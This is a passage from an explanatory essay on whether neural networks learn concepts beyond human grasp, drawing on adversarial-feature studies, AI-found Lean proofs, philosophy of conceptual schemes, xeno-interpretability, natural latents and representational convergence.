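3. They gave the picture the new class as its label, so a picture that anyone would call a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

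The new training set looks like nonsense to a person, but the network trained on it classified 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original pictures gave 95.3%.

In a harsher version, Ilyas and colleagues gave every image in a class the same wrong label, so that all the dogs might be labeled cats. A network that relied on visible shapes would then call real dogs cats and score close to zero, but the network trained on these labels scored 43.7%. On a larger collection of photographs, networks scored 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% with fixed ones.

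*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) adds two reasons to take the result seriously. Networks trained on pictures without these patterns were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs, which suggests that the patterns had helped networks classify those photographs. Several groups that doubted the result also later replicated and extended it.

Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns "non-robust" features, meaning they help predict the label until someone makes a small, deliberate change to the picture. Humans can understand some non-robust features, although Buckner treats the term as a synonym for "incomprehensible to humans". For example, the mark in the corner of the clinic's skin photographs is easy to describe, even though a small change would erase it.

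Buckner mainly asks whether these features are real or artefacts. An artefact, in his sense, is a pattern that helps with prediction but comes partly from the instrument. For example, a viewer can use a lens flare to locate the sun, though nothing in the scene has that shape. Another example is the Gibbs phenomenon in signal processing. When a sum of smooth waves approximates a sudden jump, it overshoots next to the jump, however many waves one adds. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives a misleading value for its height.

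Something can be real even if people can't see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so plumage that looks dull to a person may look strikingly patterned to them. Buckner compares neural networks to these birds. The comparison suggests that the features networks use could be real even if people can't perceive them, but it doesn't show that people can't describe them, since biologists can measure the light a feather reflects and describe a contrast they will never see.

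Buckner proposes three ways to tell real features from artefacts. Researchers can look for the cause of each type of pattern, as they did in tracing checkerboard patterns in generated pictures to a network setting, which they then corrected. They can train many different networks on the same data and see whether the pattern recurs. They can also intervene to test whether changing the pattern changes what it predicts. For example, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest on a cycling route in Germany reliably gave Buckner a visual migraine, so the migraine perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, but treating it would not have changed the trees.

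The patterns that fool one network often fool others with different designs, and even produce the same wrong labels. This is some evidence that the patterns are real, but not strong evidence, because image networks share many design choices and could share artefacts as well. As Buckner points out, researchers won't know which choices to vary until they know which ones cause which patterns.

Knowing whether the features are artefacts or real wouldn't make them readable. People may be able to explain artefacts through the network's design, as photographers explain lens flares, but if the features are real, someone would have to find out which properties of dogs and cats they track.

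### Variables without names

In *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a network derive its own variables for describing moving objects. State variables are quantities that together are enough to predict what a system will do next. A pendulum needs two, its angle and how fast the angle is changing. A double pendulum, in which a second arm hangs from the end of the first, needs four.

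Given only video, the network compressed two frames into 64 numbers and used them to predict the next two. An algorithm then estimated how many independent quantities the 64 numbers contained, and another network compressed them to about that many. The estimate was 4.7 for the double pendulum, close to the correct 4, about 8 for a lava lamp, and about 24 for a fire.

The variables predicted the motion well, but Chen and colleagues couldn't name them all. Two of the double pendulum's four variables roughly matched the angles of its arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations of known quantities, but found no good match. When they trained the system again, it found the same number of variables but different ones.

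A learned solution can look unfamiliar simply because it combines familiar quantities in an unusual way. Suppose one network describes a pendulum by its angle *a* and speed *s*, suitably scaled, while another uses *p* = *a* + *s* and *q* = *a* − *s*. Physicists have no names for *p* and *q*, but together they contain the same information, since the angle is (*p* + *q*)/2 and the speed is (*p* − *q*)/2. A network can also use nonlinear combinations, which are much harder to recognise by comparing them with one familiar quantity at a time.

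Physicists know that two angles and two angular velocities fully describe the state of an ideal double pendulum, so any other four variables that fully describe it can be calculated from those. The unnamed variables therefore don't refer to anything in the pendulum that physicists have missed, but we lack a formula for translating them into the familiar ones. Nobody has a comparable short list of quantities for a fire, so some of its 24 variables could track something that people have never singled out.

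### Verified but not understood

People can verify a mathematical proof without understanding it. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a small core program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. This works even if nobody can follow the argument, although a proof ought to be the easiest thing for people to interpret, since its purpose is to show why something must be true.

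On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released proofs by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the 722 manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI writes in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, and it supplies Lean versions of many, but not all, of the proofs.

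According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), several papers in OpenAI's collection were retracted or amended within days of its release. A senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

A readable paper alongside a verified proof doesn't guarantee understanding either. In September, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the proof's Lean code did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, someone who mastered the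 paper would understand a different argument from the one the computer checked. Similarly, a clear explanation of a neural network may describe a method the network doesn't use.

The most extreme example came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open for 167 years. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after members had confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and run it through several independent checkers.

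Mathematicians have excellent reasons to believe the result, but no human fully understands the proof yet, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard notes in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge doesn't fully understand it either, and Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* quotes his warning that his own summary of Claude's contributions "might make zero sense".

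Mathematicians disagree about what such a proof is worth. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that a theorem enters mathematics only when people have read it, criticised it and put it to use, and that solving without understanding produces "dead logical artifacts". The mathematician Benjamin Friedman says in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. Both objections concern what people gain from knowing that the Riemann proof is right, and neither gives a reason to doubt it.

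The proof is hard for people to understand mostly because it is so long. The code depends directly only on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that people have built up and checked, so any new notion in it ultimately comes from definitions that people can read. Part of the length comes from the format, since formal proofs tend to be longer than ordinary ones. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) explains the ratio between the two, called the de Bruijn factor. But Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the length of the unreleased paper as 60,000 pages, after Alpöge admitted that his earlier figure of 250,000 was a joke. Reading the paper at ten pages a day would take more than sixteen years.

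It may not stay that long. Alpöge suspects that most of it is unnecessary, and *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that an unnamed team has cut the code to about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. Proofs that people can't survey also predate this kind of AI. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts that referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and couldn't certify all of it.

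Cutting unnecessary steps may not be enough, because a proof can also be long because it lacks an idea. Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time takes 99 additions. Checking each one confirms that the total is 5,050 but doesn't show why. A much shorter method is to notice that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on form 50 pairs that each add up to 101, and this also works for the numbers up to 1,000. If the Riemann proof contains a similar idea that nobody has identified yet, naming it could help more than removing steps.

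Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, hopes that research on how programmers understand software might help people understand proofs, since a Lean proof is a kind of program. But a proof is only the model's output, so mathematicians could understand every line without learning how Claude found it.

### Four kinds of difficulty

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what someone knows, and performance, which is how well they use it. English speakers get lost in a sentence with many nested clauses even though they know all the grammar it uses, so their performance fails despite their competence. If they have never learned Mandarin, they fail to understand it because they lack competence. Firestone uses the distinction to compare people with machines, but it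 also applies to people trying to understand what a machine has learned.

A solution is **unfamiliar** if people have all the concepts needed to understand it but hadn't thought of combining them that way. The clock and pizza methods were unfamiliar until researchers worked them out. Unfamiliar solutions are human-interpretable, even if they look odd at first.

A solution is **too long** if each step makes sense but nobody can take in enough steps to predict the system without running it. Such a solution resembles the nested sentence. The longest chess wins and the Riemann proof are too long at present, but a good summary, if one exists, would change that.

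A solution is **unnamed** if it depends on a distinction that people haven't picked out but could learn. The double pendulum's mysterious variables are an example. Grandmasters have already learned some new ideas of this kind from the chess program AlphaZero. Inventing a word for the distinction is not enough unless people who learn the word can use it to predict new cases.

A solution is **possibly unnameable** if it depends on a distinction that people might never be able to learn, however they are taught. People disagree about whether such distinctions exist, and none of these cases shows that they do. The best candidates are the invisible patterns in photographs and some of the variables for the fire, but both could be merely unnamed.

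A solution can be difficult in more than one of these ways, and it can become easier as people learn more. It is hard to show that a solution is beyond "unnamed", because people may fail to learn it only because they were taught badly. Firestone describes how researchers tested whether a chimpanzee could learn a human language. They suspected that the vocal tract might be the only obstacle, so they had a human family raise a chimpanzee called Nim and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more reasonable to conclude that he lacked the capacity. Nobody has made a comparable effort to teach people the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found.

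## Whether some concepts are beyond human grasp

Failing to teach people a distinction doesn't prove that they can't grasp it, so some philosophers have tried to settle by argument whether humanly ungraspable distinctions could exist. Their examples are foreign languages, children and rats, but most of the arguments also apply to neural networks, with some changes.

### A language that nobody can translate

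A conceptual scheme, or ontology, is the set of categories in which someone describes the world. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that the Hopi language contains a picture of the world so unlike ours that nobody can "calibrate" it with English. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, points out that Whorf used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean. Davidson goes on to argue that we could never have evidence of a completely untranslatable scheme:

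1. Creatures have a conceptual scheme only if they have a language, and two schemes differ only if nobody can translate one language into the other.
2. To recognise a completely different scheme, we would have to tell that some activity was a language without translating any of it.
3. The usual proposals are that a language organises the world (or our experience of it), or that it fits the world (or our experience).
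4. Organising something means arranging the things in it, as people organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts. A language that did this would have to pick out things much as we do, so we could translate some of it.
5. Fitting all the possible evidence is the same as being true. A completely different scheme would therefore have to be "largely true but not translatable".
6. We have no understanding of truth in a language that is independent of translation.
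7. So nothing could show us that such a scheme existed.

For premise 6, Davidson relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to produce a certain kind of statement for every sentence in it. A theory for German, for example, must produce the statement "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white." Here "snow is white" translates the German sentence, so anyone who states the theory must be able to translate the language.

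This premise is the easiest to resist. Tarski's condition limits which theories of truth we can state, but a sentence might be true even if we can't state a theory that covers it. Egyptian inscriptions recorded true things about kings during the centuries when nobody could read them. Davidson could reply that people could have translated them in principle, as they eventually did. His reply would then depend on who counts as able to translate, and on how much cleverer than us they may be.

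Davidson also considers a chain of translators, in which we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we cannot understand Plutonian ourselves. He asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating anything. If she told us so, he says, we would wonder whether we had understood her. That doubt seems excessive if our translations of Saturnian had worked for years on every other subject.

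Davidson then turns to languages that we can translate only in part. If a friend calls a ketch a "yawl" (a similar sailing boat), she may have mistaken one boat for the other, or she may use "yawl" for what we call a ketch. To begin interpreting anyone, we have to assume they are right about most things, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity. When a difference remains after that, we can describe it as a difference in concepts or in beliefs, and Davidson thinks no evidence can force us to choose.

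Davidson's conclusion is about what we could recognise, and he doesn't infer that everyone shares one conceptual scheme. He says that if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same either.

Davidson also allows for smaller gaps in translation. One language may have a word for a group of things that no expression in another language picks out. We can identify the gap because we can translate enough of the surrounding language to know which things the word applies to. A machine with mostly human concepts and a few strange ones would be like this, so his argument against complete failure of translation doesn't rule it out.

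### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel opposes the view that whatever exists must be something we could conceive, and he counts Davidson among its supporters. Here, what we "could conceive" includes anything we might learn to conceive. Someone who has never seen snow may be unable to think of snow falling, but could learn to. "We" covers only minds roughly as capable as ours, so it excludes anything that only vastly cleverer beings could conceive.

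*Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) sets out the argument that Nagel attributes to his opponents. Its main premise is that if even one of our general concepts, such as existence or truth, applies to something, then concepts within our reach can fully describe it. If so, the claim "there exists something that we can't conceive" could never be true, because our concept of existence applies to anything that exists.

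Nagel replies with the example of people who permanently have a mental age of nine. They understand what it is for something to exist or be true, but they will never understand many mathematical truths because they can't acquire the concepts. If one of them argued that their concepts must be enough to express every truth, we would know that the argument was wrong. Beings whose minds are as far above ours as ours are above theirs could likewise know that the argument is wrong when we make it about our own concepts.

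The example also exposes a gap in Davidson's argument. We can translate everything these people say, but they can't translate everything we say. Davidson says he will neglect such asymmetries, but one-way translation is exactly what would put a richer conceptual scheme beyond human grasp.

Edward thinks Nagel explains why his opponents' premise seems wrong but doesn't answer Davidson's appeal to Tarski in support of a similar premise. He compares this to arguing against determinism merely by explaining why people feel they have free will.

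Edward has a different objection to the same argument. A child who knows how to play chess watches a player resign and asks why. Both players explain how the opponent could force checkmate in four moves. The child knows every concept in the explanation, such as king and move, but can't follow it and, as later tests show, never will. A truth can therefore be expressible in someone's language and still be beyond them. Edward uses this point to defend Davidson against Nagel. Davidson can say that our language can express every truth that any other language expresses, and also accept that we could never understand some of those truths.

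The chess child's difficulty is like the one everyone has with very long proofs and endgames, whereas the nine-year-olds lack the relevant concepts altogether. Only the nine-year-olds' kind of difficulty would put a concept beyond human grasp. Nagel argues by analogy that we are in their position, and this is hard to dismiss because nothing about human minds suggests that they are the best possible ones. But nobody can point to particular truths that we miss, as we can for the nine-year-olds.

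In *The View from Nowhere*, a talk named after Nagel's book, Brierley accepts the analogy with a qualification. Our concepts come from things that affect us, directly or through instruments, so we can't form any specific idea of something that could never affect us. This may limit what we can know about the universe, but it doesn't apply to neural networks, because researchers can measure every value in a network they have a copy of.

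### Limits that come with having a mind

Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, argues that if minds are part of nature, whatever lets us form some concepts easily should also prevent us from forming others, just as the genes that let us grow arms and legs prevent us from growing wings. Rats can't learn a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers (for example, turning right at the second, third, fifth and seventh junctions, and so on), no matter how long they train, because they lack the concept. Chomsky calls a question that an organism can't answer a mystery for that organism, and one it may be able to answer a problem. What is a mystery for rats may be a problem for us, and ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that we can't.

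The physicist David Deutsch, whom Chomsky cites as an opponent, holds that human progress is potentially unbounded. Both could be right, because people could keep making discoveries forever and still never reach some things, just as the even numbers go on forever without including any odd ones.

Chomsky's argument makes it likely that human minds have some limits, but it doesn't show where they are. The comparison with wings is weaker than it looks, because people can't grow wings but can build aeroplanes. Chomsky himself notes that instruments sometimes let us match the navigation of ants and bees. Unlike a rat, a person can write down a list of primes and check it at every junction of a maze. Notation and shared work may let people use concepts that no unaided human mind could handle, though perhaps not in every case.

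Whether we understand gravity, Chomsky's main historical example, depends on what counts as understanding. In Newton's theory, bodies pull on one another across empty space, which Newton himself thought absurd. According to Chomsky, scientists never made the world intelligible in the way Galileo and Descartes had wanted, and settled for intelligible theories instead. But the test for being human-interpretable is prediction, so a solution doesn't have to feel natural to pass. Gravity passes easily, since anyone who can use Newton's equation can predict where a planet will be. Something could therefore be a mystery in Chomsky's sense and still be human-interpretable.

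The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never enable it to grasp that property. He believes that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness and that human minds are closed to it, which would explain why philosophers have made so little progress on the problem.

The definition is useful because it makes closure relative to a type of mind and separates it from ignorance, but showing that it applies to a particular case is much harder. According to Pérez, one of McGinn's main reasons for thinking it does is a modular picture of the mind, in which specialised parts do different jobs. The more flexibly people can form concepts outside these specialities, the weaker this reason becomes. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) object that even if we can't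 grasp a true theory psychologically, it doesn't follow that the theory is inaccessible to us in principle, which is what McGinn wants to show. Gravity illustrates their point too, since Newton had the theory and still found it absurd.

A lack of progress is also weak evidence that a problem is beyond human grasp, because people could make just as little progress on a problem that is merely very hard. Likewise, one good idea might have been enough for people to name the unnamed variables of the double pendulum.

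### From strange minds to strange features

The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi applies a similar idea to deep learning. She holds that its abstractions are incommensurable with human ones. The term comes from the philosophy of science, where Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend applied it to successive theories, and Davidson takes it to mean "not intertranslatable". If it meant that people can't translate any of a network's abstractions, the clock network would be a counterexample, because researchers explained its method using school trigonometry. The claim is more plausible for some of a network's abstractions than for all of them.

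Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, make a limited claim of this kind about language models. They define three sets:

- *M* contains all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses.
- *H* is the part of *M* that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them.
- *X* is the rest of *M*, and its members are xeno-representations.

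A concept must be more than strange to count as a xeno-representation. Nobody has met a mermaid, but people understand the idea because they know what a woman and a fish are. A scientific hypothesis that no human would have thought of also doesn't count if people understand it once they hear it. It also isn't enough for a model to have a state that people can't name. If a model represents love as one list of numbers and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem as another, averaging the lists gives a point halfway between them, and people have no idea what that point would mean. Pierucci and colleagues say that the midpoint matters only if the model does something systematic with it.

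The definition leaves open whether *X* contains anything. They expect *H* to be large, because language models learn mostly from human writing, but they see no reason every useful distinction should be in *H*. They also suspect the known examples look so human partly because researchers mostly search for concepts they already have.

The meaning of "available" in the definition is less clear. If it means available now, *X* includes distinctions that are merely unnamed, and it shrinks whenever people learn one. If it means available to humans at all, *X* contains only distinctions that may be impossible to name. Pierucci and colleagues introduce their idea as stronger than earlier ones because it involves concepts that humans may be unable to represent. Later they write that they don't want to declare anything permanently unknowable, and hope that people may come to understand some xeno-representations.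 They say one of their hypothetical examples, a representation that makes distant words more likely to share a certain spelling feature, can be described completely in human terms, so by their definition it should be in *H*.

### Counting descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that human descriptions must leave something out. At a given point in its computation, a model's state is a list of numbers *z* = (*z*₁, ..., *z*ₘ). Let *Z* be the set of all possible states. Every property of states, such as "the model is representing Paris", corresponds to the subset of *Z* containing the states that have it, and every subset of *Z* corresponds to a property.

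A description in English, equations or code is a finite string of symbols from some alphabet. All such strings can go in a single numbered list, with the shortest first and strings of the same length in alphabetical order. Mathematicians call a collection countable if it fits in such a list, so there are only countably many descriptions, and they can specify at most countably many properties.

If *Z* is infinite, however, it has too many subsets to list, as Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century. To see why, suppose we number the states in an endless sequence of different states, and also number all the descriptions that pick out a property. We can then construct a property that includes state *n* if description *n* excludes it, and leaves it out otherwise. For example, if description 1 is "every state", we leave state 1 out, and if description 2 is "no state", we put state 2 in. The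 resulting property differs from each described property in at least one state, so it isn't on the list.

The mathematics is correct, but it shows little about what people can understand. The last paragraph described the missing property in a finite number of words. This isn't a contradiction, because the proof starts from one language with fixed meanings, and the description requires a richer language that can refer to the whole list. The proof shows that every language leaves out some property, but it doesn't identify any property that no language could express.

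The same gap exists wherever there are infinitely many things. There are uncountably many sets of whole numbers, so most of them have no description in any given language. People don't conclude from this that arithmetic is full of alien concepts, because nearly all these sets are arbitrary collections with no pattern. Pierucci and colleagues grant that most properties of a model's states are arbitrary in the same way. They count something as a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and plays a part in what the model computes.

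That condition excludes the properties the argument was about. A trained network is a finite program with finitely many weights, each stored with limited precision, so the program and its weights together are a finite description of every distinction the network makes. No actual network can therefore use a property that has no finite description.

Pierucci and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks have finitely many states, which reduces the gap to one of complexity. With *N* states there are 2ᴺ properties, and people could in principle describe any of them by listing the states that have it. Twenty on-or-off nodes have 1,048,576 states. A typical property of these states has no description much shorter than a list of over a million yes-or-no answers, one for each state.

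A small network couldn't use a typical property like that either. If the rest of the network has 1,000 weights, each stored in 16 bits, it has at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, while the twenty nodes have 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ properties. The network can learn to respond only to the tiny fraction of properties that its weights can express, and those all have comparatively short descriptions.

Even a short description may not help people. Pierucci and colleagues count code and equations as descriptions, so a printout of a network's weights is one. The counting argument compares all properties with those that have a finite description, but it has no bearing on the important question of which finite descriptions people can use. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether trained models have xeno-representations.

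### Locating something without understanding it

An experiment of this kind has to study a representation before anyone knows what it means. Pierucci and colleagues therefore distinguish designation, which specifies the representation under study, from interpretation, which states in human concepts what it represents. Researchers can designate a representation by its coordinates, or by a procedure that finds it again in new runs. They can then intervene on it and measure the effects.

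Suppose that *Z* now stands for the strength of one candidate pattern and *Y* for something measurable in the output, such as how often the model refuses a request. Researchers raise the pattern's strength from *z* to *z* + δ and check whether the probabilities of the outcomes change:

P(*Y* | do(*Z* = *z* + δ)) ≠ P(*Y* | do(*Z* = *z*))

The word "do" means that the researchers set the value themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. They also need to push the model equally hard in random directions for comparison, because almost any large disturbance will change its output. And they should test the effect on new data, since a search through thousands of patterns and outcomes will turn up some strong relationships by chance.

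A good candidate for a xeno-representation would appear reliably and have specific effects, but every attempt to say what it means would give a poor or unstable answer. Similarly, biologists have found structure in sperm whales' calls, including rhythm, tempo and ornamentation, but still don't know what much of it is for.

This partly answers Davidson, who asked what could show that an activity involves concepts if we can't translate it. The interpreter he imagined knew only which sentences a speaker held true. Researchers studying a network can also see its weights and activity, change them and run it again. If removing a pattern reliably makes the model worse at one kind of task, they know the model uses that pattern, even if they can't translate it. They can show this even for an image network, which has no language and so falls outside Davidson's first premise.

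A defender of Davidson could reply that this evidence reveals a working part, which needn't be a concept. Removing a particular screw from a clock also has reliable and specific effects, but the screw doesn't represent anything. Researchers can run only one of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's three tests for representation, the removal test, without knowing what a pattern stands for. The tests of information and misrepresentation require a way to tell which inputs have the property the pattern stands for.

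They may be able to do this without a name for the property. They could collect 500 inputs that strongly activate the pattern, then train a separate program to recognise others like them from the inputs alone. If its predictions held for new inputs, this would be good evidence that the pattern tracks something in the world. The lack of a word for it would be a local gap in translation, of the kind Davidson accepts.

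Davidson's point about charity is still a problem. Suppose a pattern activates for dogs and for a few foxes. We could call it a dog detector that makes mistakes, or a detector for a category that includes dogs and those foxes. Davidson would say that nothing forces us to choose, but a network's performance gives us further evidence. If the model does better at its task because it groups those foxes with dogs, it is less plausible to call them mistakes. Similarly, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on labels that looked wrong to people, and the networks then classified ordinary photographs correctly.

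Charity can also lead interpreters to read their own ideas into a network. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that people who simplify a network to make it readable introduce their own categories, which they may then mistake for the network's. A readable translation could therefore use a familiar word for a strange concept and hide the difference.

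Pafla and colleagues connect understanding with what people can do. They imagine a clinic that uses a simple score to decide whether a patient with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. An abnormal heart trace adds 1 point, a raised level of the protein troponin adds 1, being over 65 adds 0.5, and a clear cause outside the heart subtracts 1. Patients with at least 2 points go straight to the specialist. A 70-year-old with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points, so the staff know that a raised troponin result would bring the score to 2.5 and change the decision. A chatbot in the same clinic gives fluent reasons, but nobody can tell from them what a new result would change.

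The same reasoning blurs the line between designation and interpretation for a network's internal patterns. Suppose researchers learned when a pattern appears and what each change to it does, so well that they could predict new cases as the clinic staff do. Pierucci and colleagues would say that there might still be no compact answer to what the pattern represents. But the researchers would have a new concept, even if its only name were a number, and the pattern would be human-interpretable. If they could predict new cases only by running the network, the pattern might simply be too complicated to follow.

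To show that a concept is beyond human grasp, researchers would have to rule out that people fail to learn it only because its description is too long or because it is taught badly. The best evidence would be a pattern that a small program could learn to recognise from examples but people could not, even with the same examples, good instruments and years of practice. All of the candidates from Pierucci and colleagues are hypothetical so far.

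## Whether networks converge on the same concepts, and on human ones

Networks learn about the same world that people do, so they may end up with much the same concepts, few of them beyond human grasp. This hope depends on convergence, the tendency of separately trained systems to arrive at similar representations. Discussions of convergence often run together three claims:

- Networks agree with one another in how they represent things.
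- They agree because the world has a structure that any good learner would find.
- What they agree on is human-interpretable.

None of these claims implies the next. Two networks trained on the same human writing could agree because they learned the same mistakes from it, so their agreement doesn't prove that they found real structure. People may also be unable to understand structure that is real. For example, the invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied are useful to networks with different designs, yet people can't say what they are.

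### Two hundred thermometers

A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that learners of many different designs would find useful. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical version of this idea in terms of latent variables, which are quantities that a learner doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe.

Suppose a hall's temperature is a whole number of degrees, and 200 thermometers measure it. Each reading has its own random error, typically about one degree. Alice divides the thermometers into two batches of 100, with readings *X*₁ and *X*₂. She explains the readings by a latent variable Λ, the hall's temperature. A latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy.

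Mediation means that once Alice knows Λ, one batch tells her nothing more about the other:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ)

The temperature meets this condition. Before Alice knows the temperature, high readings in one batch lead her to expect high readings in the other. Once she knows it, only the random errors remain unknown, and the errors in one batch are unrelated to those in the other.

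Redundancy means that either batch alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. Here both functions average the readings and round the result to the nearest degree. This gives the wrong temperature less than once in a million times with 100 thermometers, but about 62% of the time with one. The temperature is therefore natural for the two large batches but not for two single readings.

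Other summaries of the hall meet only one condition. "Above freezing" is redundant, since you can tell it from either batch. But it doesn't mediate, because among halls above freezing, a warm first batch still makes a warm second batch more likely. The full list of readings in the first batch trivially mediates, but it isn't redundant, because you can't recover the first batch's random errors from the second.

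Now suppose that Bob, who may be a machine or an alien, makes the same predictions about the readings but explains them with his own latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Bob's variable also mediates between the batches, it determines the temperature. If his variable left open whether the hall was at 20 or 21 degrees, each batch could indicate either temperature, but the two batches would always agree. Bob could then learn something about one batch from the other that he couldn't learn from his variable, which mediation rules out.

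They also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use either batch as his variable, because each trivially mediates. So Alice can be sure of finding her concept in Bob's only if she could work it out from either batch alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The proofs allow for small errors. For example, suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in the first. The second batch alone would leave 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that result, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. According to the theorem, knowing the coin's bias must then leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it.

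The guarantee works in only one direction. Under it, Alice can find the temperature in Bob's variable, but that variable may contain much more than the temperature, and she has no guarantee of being able to express the rest. If Alice is a person and Bob is a network, the network has counterparts to people's natural concepts but may also have concepts that people lack. People would have no guarantee of being able to translate a goal that depended on one of those additional concepts.

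The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two batches and agree on how to divide up what they observe. Even then, it shows only that some function maps Bob's variable to Alice's. That function could be very hard to find, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that matching words to natural latents remains hard. Many parts of the world may have no natural latent.

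Wentworth and Lorell expect many kinds of learner to use natural latents where these exist. A natural latent is the smallest summary that mediates, which suits a system with limited capacity, and the largest that is redundant, which suits a system that can't rely on any single input. This argument is informal, and experiments are needed to show whether real networks converge. Wentworth and Lorell cite the best-known experiments as part of their evidence that networks do converge.

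### Plato's cave

In Plato's allegory of the cave, prisoners see only shadows on a wall and never the objects that cast them. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compare photographs and sentences to such shadows. They propose that networks trained on different data, and for different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind them. They give three reasons to expect this:

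- Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options.
- If a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to reach it.
- Networks tend to find simple ways to fit their data, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency is stronger in larger ones.

They also describe an idealised world in which convergence is certain. In it, a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs picked at random. It does best when the similarity it assigns to a pair equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of the ratio of how often the two occur together to how often they would by chance. Suppose snow and sledges each appear in 10% of moments, so that by chance they would appear together in 1%. If they appear together in 4%, their similarity is log 4, or about 1.39.

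If each event corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, any two pictures occur together as often as the two matching sentences do, so a network trained on the pictures and one trained on the sentences learn the same similarities. Real pictures and sentences don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues ask how words could fully describe a total solar eclipse, or how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that when two sources of data contain different information, the information they share limits how far the representations can agree.

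To measure agreement, Huh and colleagues used the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which compares an image network and a language model even though their internal numbers have nothing in common. The image network processes some photographs, the language model processes their captions, and for each item the researchers list the *k* items that each network represents as most similar to it. The score is the average share of the two lists that overlaps. Here is an invented case with five items and *k* = 2:

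| Item | Nearest by photograph | Nearest by caption | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, moon | 1 of 2 |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, lamp | 1 of 2 |
| Moon | lamp, wolf | wolf, lamp | 2 of 2 |
| Lamp | moon, cat | cat, dog | 1 of 2 |

The five shares are 1, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so the score is 3.5/5 = 0.7. Two unrelated networks would score 0.5 on average, because each item has only four possible neighbors. In general, the chance score for *n* items is *k*/(*n* − 1). Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and *k* = 10, for which chance is about 0.01.

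Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with image networks. In a separate comparison of 78 image networks, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. But the highest agreement between language and image networks was only about 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

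### Maps and neighbours

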